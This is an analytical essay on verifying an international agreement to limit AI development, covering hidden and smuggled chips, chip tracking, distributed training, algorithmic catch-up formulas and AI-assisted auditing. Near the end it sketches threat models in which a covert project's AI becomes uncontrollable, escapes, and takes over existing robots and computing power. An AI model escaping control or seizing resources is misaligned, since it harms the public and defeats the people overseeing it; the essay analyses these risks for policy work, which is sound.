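Outsiders may also learn late how far automation has gone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. A treaty meant to take effect just before AI could do the research might therefore come several months too late, even with honest companies and experienced evaluators.

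### What a covert project would still need

A project that replaces researchers with AI is harder to find because it employs fewer people, but easier to find because it needs more chips. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some use up to $23,000. For 50 researchers, that is about $44 million a year at the median rate and $420 million at the highest. At about $31,000 per chip, those sums would buy about 1,400 and 13,000 H100s respectively. This conversion is crude because list prices include a profit and chips last longer than a year. Still, the lower figure is far below the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre, and the higher one is slightly above it.

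The agents' experiments also need chips, so a shortage slows the research. In the research agenda for AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a member of the group estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would make AI-driven progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. At that rate, a covert project with a tenth of a leading company's research computing would need about six years to make an advance that takes the company one. TasteVal weakens this argument somewhat, since an AI that chooses experiments well gets more out of each chip. The leading companies would have the same advantage, so the covert project would not catch up with them, but it could reach a dangerous capability sooner than one would expect from its stock of chips.

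Even when AI does the research, people still have to build the site, connect the power and replace broken machines. An electrician could witness a violation just by seeing the racks, without knowing anything about AI research, because under the halt any unregistered cluster above 16 H100-equivalents breaks the rules. A state could avoid this problem by running the project inside a declared data centre, where builders and technicians would see nothing unusual, but it would then have to deceive the auditors.

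A covert project would also need AI that can do the research, and how hard that is to get depends on when the agreement starts. If states halt development before such AI exists, a cheater has to create it with hidden chips and human experts, and inspectors can still look for both. If they sign afterwards, American companies will already have the models, and an official could copy one onto a portable drive before inspectors arrive. China would have to train its own or steal one. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the model itself.

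Better security might prevent that theft. In the *AI 2040* story, the two governments stop scaling up their models until they are confident they can protect them, and resume in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says this date could slip, but the plan depends on the governments eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible. A cheater could also train its own model on the answers of a legal one, a method called distillation, and the group is still looking for better ways to limit what a cheater could gain from it. The need to obtain a model is therefore a strong obstacle only under an early agreement, which supports MIRI's case for signing before AI does the research.

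AI could also help inspectors. Scher and Thiergart propose that any AI system that develops algorithms should keep logs of its activities and observations for a trusted verifier. AI agents do much of their work in text and code that a computer can store, whereas human researchers can make decisions in conversation and leave no record. At a declared site, inspectors might therefore learn more about an automated laboratory than about a human one. But they would first have to know that the logs were complete, and they would get no logs from an undeclared site.

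Reading those logs would expose trade secrets, so the AI Futures Project wants faster work on auditing that preserves privacy. For example, an AI system could examine a company's records and report to the inspectors only whether it found a violation. Both governments would have to trust that system, and neither is likely to trust one that the other built alone.

The group would also like to speed up the development of lie detectors, if the work is open and no single government or company can take control of the technology. Baker and colleagues agree that a detector more reliable than today's could make interviews much more informative, but because it could be abused, they don't recommend developing one. Even a weak detector would be effective against a small project if inspectors could question everyone in it. If the detector had an independent 10% chance of catching each liar, interviewing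 50 liars would expose the project 99.5% of the time.

Those 50 people would be hard to test because a state would leave them off its list of AI researchers. Testing everyone with relevant skills would produce many false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest people, testing the 5,000 technical staff of the top companies would lead to about 250 false accusations. The detector might work better on the ministers and intelligence chiefs who would have to approve a large covert project. The other side already knows their names, and they would still know about the project if AI did the research, though they would have to agree to take the test.

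## How many chips could be hidden as chips spread

A covert project that used AI to do its research would need fewer people but more chips, so inspectors would depend more on counting chips. They would have to find the chips that already exist and track each new one from the factory.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Inspectors would start with sales records. Nvidia, its competitors and the companies that build servers know who bought their chips in recent years, so inspectors can ask about any chip that was sold but not declared. For example, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. Investigators therefore know that about 50,000 chips are missing and who bought them, though the gap doesn't prove that the chips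 went to China.

Chips also need electricity. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them use as much as a large town, not counting cooling. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would visit any site with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants. They would need no special equipment, because a large data centre is unmistakable from the inside.

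Smaller sites are harder to find. The treaty's drafters estimate the difficulty in notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. They think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find. MIRI's timetable allows ten days to find clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and 100 days to find those above 100.

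Most chips are in large sites, which helps inspectors. 80,000 Hours reports Kokotajlo's estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest sites together hold 4.9 million H100-equivalents, using the higher of its figures for Colossus 2. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing power. Governments with a right to inspect should be able to find much more than that.

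This concentration helps China check the United States more than the reverse. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home and could rent roughly another million abroad. Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest, has less than 5% of that domestic total. The rest is spread over many companies, so American inspectors would have to visit more sites than Chinese inspectors to find the same number of chips.

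They would also depend on the Chinese government for access. A government looking for chips that its own citizens have kept can order owners to report them, search buildings and run sting operations. A foreign government can't do most of this without help from the host government, which in a covert project is the one under suspicion. The same problem limits technical proposals for monitoring declared data centres. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft from June 2026, leaves chip tracking out of its proposal but calls it "a very important, upstream problem" and predicts that the solutions will be more political than technical.

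### Following new chips from the factory

New chips should be easier to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to a United Nations brief (2025). Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. TSMC's most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML can make them. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, which is on the same website as the treaty notes.

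Inspectors could work inside the factories. MIRI suggests that they install cameras, count components at several stages of production, and confirm that the factory destroys defective parts. They would then accompany the chips to declared data centres.

Nvidia is a weaker chokepoint than it was. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the computing power it shipped in the previous quarter. Inspectors who followed only Nvidia's sales would miss all of these TPUs, so counting chips at the factories and memory suppliers makes more sense.

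A chip can still disappear after it leaves the factory. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments, but only those already under investigation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's paper describes another method, which roughly locates a chip by measuring delays in the signals it exchanges with several servers. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, which a well-resourced state could extract from a current chip and use to fake the location.

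The treaty's drafters cite an estimate that chips secure enough for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then retrofit existing chips in one or two years, if inspectors were already tracking those chips. Until then, they think the only feasible options are to move chips into monitored buildings or destroy them.

### How China's own production weakens the chokepoints

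ChinaTalk estimates that China has 1.8 million H100-equivalents and that about half of them, 904,000, came from Chinese companies, mainly Huawei. The 90% confidence range for the Chinese companies' share is 560,000 to 1.1 million. Nvidia and Broadcom have no sales records for these chips, so American inspectors would have to rely on the accounts of Huawei and other Chinese firms. The Chinese government could order those firms to alter their accounts.

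China's chip factories remain far behind. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fewer than half the chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC for the same generation of technology. SMIC can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, and export controls limit China's access to high-bandwidth memory. The US House Select Committee on competition with China found that the country cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it wants.

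Inspectors have fewer chips to count at a factory that makes fewer, but a low yield makes the counting harder because they must also account for the defective chips. One chip in ten is defective at TSMC, compared with more than half at SMIC.

Chinese production has also been less separate from the Taiwanese supply chain than export controls were meant to ensure. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for Huawei front companies. If each die had become a working Ascend 910B, Huawei's older AI chip, the total would be about 670,000 H100-equivalents at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. TSMC says it followed all the rules, and it has stopped supplying the customer involved. Analysts discovered the link by taking chips apart. So even TSMC, at the narrowest point in the supply chain, may not know where its products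 end up.

Huawei also stockpiled dies and high-bandwidth memory before controls took effect, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Inspectors at the factories from the first day of an agreement could count everything made from then on, but they would have to rely on Huawei's own records to work out what it already had.

Huawei's chips are easier to find by their power use than American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger, which uses Huawei's chips, needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and that Colossus 2, which uses mostly American chips, needs less than half of that. At those rates, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 210 megawatts with Huawei's chips and under 90 megawatts with the chips in Colossus 2. Smuggled American chips would be easier for a Chinese covert project to hide, because they need less power and the sales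 records give the wrong location.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

The analysts estimated the number in two ways. First, they added up the cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains described in indictments and press investigations. These total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest, the Supermicro case, accounts for about 141,000. Federal prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia (Fortune, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

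Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raised the total to account for undetected smuggling. Its analysts guess that investigators have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. They based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000.

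The other method starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Journalists have found dozens of vendors, and Epoch AI estimates there were 38 to 150 in 2024. The analysts multiplied the number of vendors by estimated sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000.

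Combining the two methods gives a narrower interval than either method alone. The narrower interval is justified if the methods' errors are independent, but they share some cases and both rely heavily on what journalists happened to find.

Other estimates are lower, but they overlap with Epoch AI's:

| Source | Period | Chips smuggled | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 | about 103,000 |
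| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | about 378,000 | about 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | about 466,000 | about 660,000 |

CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The two later estimates differ partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. All of these figures could change quickly. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

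Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that lets American officials approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of denying them by default. Legal sales would give China more computing power, but they would also leave records that could make a later agreement easier to verify. Epoch AI is unsure whether smuggling has grown or shrunk since the rule changed and prosecutors broke up several large operations.

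### Why a smuggled chip is not necessarily a hidden one

Smuggling chips into China breaks American export law, but the chips would violate an AI agreement only if China failed to declare them. Most smuggled chips probably do ordinary commercial work, and their owners would have little reason to hide them if the government ordered everyone to report their chips. MIRI's draft assumes that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had already reached China illegally, yet a MIRI researcher guesses that only 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would escape monitoring.

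Smuggling still makes a declaration much harder to check. If China declared 400,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, that would be within Epoch AI's range, but so would 1.5 million. American inspectors couldn't tell from sales records whether the declaration omitted another million, so they would have to trace the chips through vendors, power use and interviews.

Units can also cause large errors in these estimates. A reader of the ChinaTalk article points to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if those are 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, but only 800,000 if they are 8-bit operations. H100-equivalents also measure only arithmetic and leave out memory. China's 1.5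 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with export controls, count as only 224,000 H100s, although ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference. An agreement would therefore need to count physical chips by model and serial number, and use H100-equivalents only for comparisons.

The AI Futures Project's percentages measure several different things. *Introducing Plan A* applies its figure of 1.5% for unlocated chips both to the world's chips and to China's alone. A member of the group separately gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. In one branch of the *AI 2040* story, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the world's 200 million.

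Applying each estimate to a world total of 20 million, roughly the figure at the end of 2025, makes them easier to compare:

| Estimate | What it describes | H100-equivalents out of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher's guess | All chips that escape monitoring | 10,000 to 500,000 |
| 1.5% of the world's chips | Chips that governments fail to locate | 300,000 |
| 1.5% of the chips inside China | Chips China could hide at home | 27,000 |
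| 0.5% of the world's computing power | What a competent Chinese project could divert | 100,000 |
| 0.25% of the world's computing power | The covert project in the story | 50,000 |

These estimates are closer than they first appear, and all fall within MIRI's range. But this is weak confirmation, because that range spans a factor of 50 and every figure is a judgement by someone who wants an agreement. No government has ever tried to round up AI chips. For an agreement signed at the end of 2025, a reasonable central guess seems to be about 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents, though the true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

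### A fixed percentage of a growing stock

The number that matters for safety is how many chips are hidden, and this can grow even if inspectors always find the same percentage:

hidden chips = share that inspectors miss × total number of chips

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose the total grows at the same rate from 20 million at the end of 2025, and that inspectors always miss 0.5% of it.

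| End of year | World total | Hidden if inspectors miss 0.5% | Share they must find to leave only 100,000 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 100,000 | 99.5% |
| 2026 | 50 million | 250,000 | 99.8% |
| 2027 | 125 million | 625,000 | 99.92% |
| 2028 | 312 million | 1.6 million | 99.97% |

To keep the number of hidden chips the same at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2025, inspectors would have to cut the share they miss by a factor of almost 16. The *AI 2040* story assumes slower growth, but missing 0.5% of its 200 million chips would still leave a million hidden.

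However, the share of chips that inspectors miss might not stay constant. Most new chips are going into enormous data centres that are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while additions to the world's total have doubled about every nine months. If the hidden stock comes mainly from small purchases and smuggling, it should grow more slowly than the total. That may not hold, because Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling roughly tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

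An agreement would also make new chips harder to hide, because inspectors could track them from the factory. Suppose states sign when the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, with 0.5% hidden, and manufacturers then make another 150 million under inspection. If one in 10,000 of the new chips escapes, the hidden stock grows from 250,000 to 265,000. If states instead wait until the world has 200 million and inspectors still miss 0.5%, the hidden stock is 1 million. These leak rates are invented, but with almost any plausible rates, chips made before an agreement are a bigger problem than those made after it. Delay therefore makes verification harder, because inspectors will later have to trace every chip sold in the meantime.

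Governments could reduce that problem by counting chips now. They don't need a treaty to keep sales records by serial number, estimate each other's stocks, or require cloud companies to identify their customers. The United States has no such public rule for cloud companies, according to ChinaTalk. That is why ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power China rents abroad ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

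Hidden chips also wear out. MIRI knows of no good estimate of the failure rate, but one commenter on Plan A understood that most chips break after about five years of use. If a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year, a hidden stock of 250,000 would fall to about 148,000 after five years. If a fifth fail each year, it would fall to about 82,000. Replacements would be hard to get if inspectors controlled new production. Nvidia would not service smuggled clusters, though other engineers might learn to repair them.

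Chip wear would slow a covert project but not necessarily stop it. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.5 each year. A project that lost a fifth of its hidden chips each year could still do 20% more each year with the rest, because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Its effective computing power would shrink only if chips failed faster or the agreement slowed research more.

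### Many small clusters

A cheater that spread its chips over many small sites would have to train models over slow connections, but methods for doing so have improved.

MIRI's original draft prohibited networking small clusters together to train a model, but violations were hard to prove. If inspectors found a cluster below the registration threshold, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reviews the published experiments and presents a simulator to estimate how well such a network could train a frontier-scale model.

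MIRI then changed its registration rule so that owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A model takes up memory while it trains, and a limit on arithmetic alone does not limit how large a model each site can handle. In the simulator, the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret network and requires five times as many sites. These figures could be far off, because the simulator extrapolates from small experiments to a scale that nobody has tried.

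For a state with a large budget, the number of sites is a bigger obstacle than the doubled cost. MIRI expects a network to need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians to set it up and maintain it. If each site had a one in 10,000 chance of being discovered each year, inspectors would have a 33% chance of finding at least one of 4,000 sites within a year, and an 86% chance with 20,000 sites. As with insiders, the chances would be lower if the same government guarded every site and chose every technician. Finding one site would also help only if it led inspectors to the others. MIRI hopes challenge inspections would reveal the links between sites, but an American or Chinese veto could block those inspections.

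A scattered network also needs as many hidden chips as a single site, and more if slow connections leave some of them idle part of the time. A state that had hidden only 10,000 H100s could not put one in each of 20,000 places. With 500,000 H100s, the top of the MIRI researcher's range, it could fill more than 31,000 clusters up to the registration limit. The protection the rule gives therefore depends mostly on how many chips inspectors find when the agreement begins.

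## When a small hidden project becomes dangerous

A fixed number of hidden chips becomes more dangerous over time, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents might be too few to build a dangerous AI system this year but more than enough a few years later. A government therefore could not judge how much to worry from the number of chips its rival had hidden, even if it knew that number exactly.

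### How fast the need for computing power falls

Analysts describe algorithmic progress with a yearly factor, *g*. If *g* is 3, the computing power needed for the same capability falls to a third each year.

The most quoted value is 3, which MIRI's draft treaty uses. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others, which covered language models released between 2012 and 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale, and its main method gives about 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author admits that this guess could easily change.

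The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it measures how fast the least computing power used to reach that level fell. The drop was by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. The post's final estimate is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. As a check, it compares two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training computing. The method is very noisy, with results for single levels ranging from 2 to about 30,000. A critic in the comments called it unreliable but agreed that a factor of 3 a year was too low.

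MIRI's figure describes catching up with an existing system, which is easier than building the first one. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train its model on a better model's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing power. The right value of *g* therefore depends partly on the agreement. Under a halt, the lower estimates of *g* fit better because nobody has built the dangerous system and a covert project has nothing to copy. If declared projects keep advancing, a covert project can imitate them, and the higher estimates become relevant.

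### How long a hidden project takes to catch up

Suppose that a covert project has 1/*G* of the computing power it needs. After *t* years the need has fallen by a factor of *g*^*t*, so the project has enough once *g*^*t* equals *G*:

years to catch up = ln G / ln g

If 100,000 chips are hidden and a dangerous system would take 20 million, roughly the world's total at the end of 2025, *G* is 200. If the system would take 1 million, *G* is 10. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody knows how much computing power dangerous capabilities require.

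| Yearly factor (g) | Years if G = 10 | Years if G = 200 | Years if G = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 13.1 | 17.0 |
| 1.3 | 8.8 | 20.2 | 26.3 |

The speed of research affects when a hidden project becomes dangerous more than the number of hidden chips does. *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing that China could secretly divert. At *g* = 3, that fourteenfold range changes the date by only 2.4 years. Finding half of the hidden chips would delay the project by about eight months at *g* = 3 and by more than two and a half years at *g* = 1.3, so searching for chips gains much more time if the agreement also slows research.

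The formula assumes that the hidden stock of chips stays the same size. If a fifth of the chips fail each year, the project's effective factor is 0.8*g*, and at *g* = 1.5 a 200-fold gap takes 29 years to close instead of 13.

The table also assumes a training run of fixed length. A project could train for two years instead of three months and get eight times as much computation from the same chips. At *g* = 3 this hardly helps, because a project that waited for better methods would finish at about the same time. At *g* = 1.3, the longer run would let the project finish in about 14 years instead of 20. So an agreement that slows research would delay a hidden project somewhat less than the table suggests.

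Progress can also come in jumps. One more improvement as large as the transformer, which cut the computing needed about sevenfold, would move the date 1.8 years earlier at *g* = 3 and 7.5 years earlier at *g* = 1.3.

The formula also leaves out factors that help the inspectors. A real project needs chips for experiments and failed attempts, and then more chips to run the finished model. The formula also assumes that the project gets every new method automatically, but somebody has to discover each one and the project has to learn of it.

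The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to take much longer than the formula gives at *g* = 3. In *Introducing Plan A*, the group calculates that a state with 1.5% of its chips hidden would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) and gain a decisive advantage. In the branch of the *AI 2040* story where China cheats, the covert project has 1/400 of the world's computing power and seems to reach superintelligence in about 2044. One reader objected that the project takes over ten years to do one year's work, since companies in the story were about a year from superintelligence when the deal took effect. A member of the group replied that computing power drives progress and the project has very little of it.

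These estimates imply a low *g* in the formula. A 400-fold gap takes 14 years to close if *g* is about 1.5. If the dangerous system needs as many chips as the whole world has, a project with 1.5% of them faces a 67-fold gap, which takes more than a decade to close only if *g* is below about 1.5. At *g* = 3, the 400-fold gap would close in about five and a half years and the 67-fold gap in about four.

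The group has reasons to expect slower progress, since Plan A restricts research and a project with few chips can run few experiments. But its estimate of a decade then depends on governments holding research back. Members also disagree about the danger. One gave the 10% chance of a covert project secretly matching top human experts before 2040, but another puts the risk that such a project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force its parties to act, at around 20%.

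### Whether an agreement can slow research

Limits on chips would probably not be enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time, and estimates how much computing the original experiments took. MIRI's two-thirds figure for a limit of 16 H100s comes from these estimates. Even with a limit of eight H100s, half of the innovations would have been possible. The transformer experiments took about 4×10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could perform in 14 hours.

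Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failures and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. The amount of hardware used to develop these innovations has also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, and a limit of 16 H100s would be a much bigger obstacle. But researchers who were short of chips would look for ideas they could test with few of them.

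MIRI's draft treaty addresses this gap with its list of approved methods for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The list would start with all the major known methods, and inspectors would check each developer's code against it, probably using software. A method not on the list would be evidence of banned research. People could still invent methods and try them on a few chips, but inspectors would catch them if they tested those methods in a larger run at a declared site.

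Those larger tests matter because many ideas stop working when developers scale them up. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Barnett's figures mostly leave out the later work of proving ideas in bigger models. But a covert project with its own chips doesn't need a declared site to run these tests. With 10,000 hidden H100s, it could exceed 10^22 FLOP in about 20 minutes. The list would still stop it from benefiting from large tests that others run legally.

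Algorithmic progress may also depend on scale because some advances help more in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from small models and measured how much more computing the models then needed. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Most of the rest seems to come from the transformer, whose efficiency advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the run. In their experiments, this advantage rose from about 6 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3×10^16. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly predicts that hardware limits will slow advances that help mainly in large runs, while advances that help at any scale could continue.

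If this is right, a cap on the size of training runs would itself reduce *g*, because much of the measured progress came from using the same few ideas in ever larger runs. The evidence is thin, since Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the results to 10^23. The finding is also less reassuring about a state than about a university. A state's covert project with 100,000 H100s could perform about 6×10^26 FLOP in three months, more than Grok 4's training took, so it could use methods that only work at large scale.

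An agreement could also restrict the researchers. If the MIRI researcher is right that progress would slow to a third of its pace without the top 500 people, and if this means the computing needed would halve a third as often, *g* would fall from 3 to about 1.4. A 200-fold gap would then take 14 years to close instead of five. That would be a large delay from restricting 500 people, but AI that can do the research would shorten it.

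Regulators would also have to recognise banned research when they saw it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper about a dataset for making its AI smoother to use. Academics start to feel that the model has also become smarter, though standard benchmarks don't show it. The paper is too vague for anyone to reconstruct what the company did. This could happen often. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most recent progress, and improving a dataset can look like ordinary product work.

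If a halt did stop open research, governments would lose their best evidence of how fast a secret project could be moving. The MIRI researcher discusses one remedy, a closely supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as a covert project might have. It would show how far a cheater could have got, but only by developing the technology the treaty is meant to prevent. The researcher takes no firm position on the idea.

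### What open research gives away

A member of the AI Futures Project has estimated how much progress would leak to covert projects under Plan A's open research and under two more secretive policies:

- **Total research transparency:** developers publish all their training code and algorithms, but protect their models and some of their data.
- **Filtered transparency:** selected auditors and researchers see the code in long-term isolation, and send out only the safety information that both sides have agreed to share.
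- **Algorithmic security:** the auditors work in isolation and send out almost nothing beyond an occasional yes or no.

The estimates assume that half of progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from larger training runs. A covert project can benefit from someone else's larger run only by stealing the model, so that half leaks much less. (The published table describes the shares in the second column below as "defended", but its totals are correct only if these are the shares that leak.)

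| Policy | Progress in algorithms and data that leaks | All progress that leaks | Safety information that reaches the public | Years to close a 200-fold gap at g = 3 | The same at g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 38% | 90% | 7 | 20 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 24% | 40% | 10 | 28 |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7% | 0% | 34 | 93 |

The last two columns apply the catch-up formula to the leaked algorithms and data, assuming that a project receiving 67% of the progress moves 67% as fast in logarithmic terms. They leave out anything the project discovers itself, so the longest times are far too optimistic.

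Even so, the table suggests that slowing research can do more than hiding it. If states publish everything but reduce *g* to 1.5, the gap takes twice as long to close as under filtered transparency at *g* = 3, and far more safety information reaches the public. Publication might also help slow research, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors can copy at once. That effect may be weak, since Google developed the transformer and still published it, and many researchers would keep looking for better methods without a financial reward.

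Some progress is also hard to copy from a paper. The AI Futures Project mentions large libraries of training environments (the simulated tasks on which AI systems practise) and software designed around particular chips. A covert project might have to rebuild these itself.

### Relative advantage and absolute danger

Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips than a halt can, because legal projects keep advancing. Suppose a covert project starts with a thirtieth of a leading company's computing power and never adds to it, while the company doubles its own each year. After five years the company has nearly 1,000 times as much, so the project falls further behind even if it learns every new algorithm. Kokotajlo thinks a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours.

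But the hidden project could still lose control of its AI. If an AI system becomes uncontrollable at some fixed level of capability, the catch-up formula gives the time the project would take to reach that level, whether or not rivals are ahead, and open research would shorten that time. The declared projects' lead would help only if their AI systems were good enough at defence to contain an escaped one.

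One of Plan A's authors illustrates the danger under a halt with a scenario set in 2040, after the world has dismantled its chip industry. A project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient since 2030. The project is a few years away from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few years. The scenario requires *g* to be only about 1.3 to 1.6.

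He was replying to a commenter who thinks a halt would be safer in this respect. A covert AI in a world without advanced robots or large data centres would have to build its own factories and drones, and other states would probably notice and bomb them. Under Plan A, it could take over some of the robots and computing power that already exist. This argument is good when the cheater wants to conquer its rivals by conventional means, but weaker when an AI could do great damage with little equipment, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

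### When a university's computers are enough

If *g* stays above 1, the computing power needed for a dangerous system eventually falls below any limit that inspectors can enforce. MIRI's draft would let people own clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for a year can perform about 4×10^23 FLOP. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^28 FLOP today, an invented figure about 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. That is 25,000 times what the cluster can perform in a year. The requirement would fall to the cluster's level in about 9 years at *g* = 3, 15 years at *g* = 2 and 25 years at *g* = 1.5.

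These dates may be too early, because the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that progress is slower for small runs. There may also be a minimum amount of computing power below which no method works, but it could be very low. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and an H100's peak rate is about twice that. The comparison is rough and concerns running a mind rather than training one. In reply to a similar worry, a member of the AI Futures Project said that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that they are hard to find.

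Chips also get cheaper. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. This helps a university buying new equipment but not a state with a fixed hidden stock of chips. If *g* is 3, the cost of reaching a given capability with new equipment falls almost fourfold each year.

*Introducing Plan A* concludes that once academic-grade hardware is enough for a dangerous project, rivals can no longer make a deal that works without trust, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. A state couldn't rely on a rival government's promise either, since that government might not know what was happening in its own universities. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

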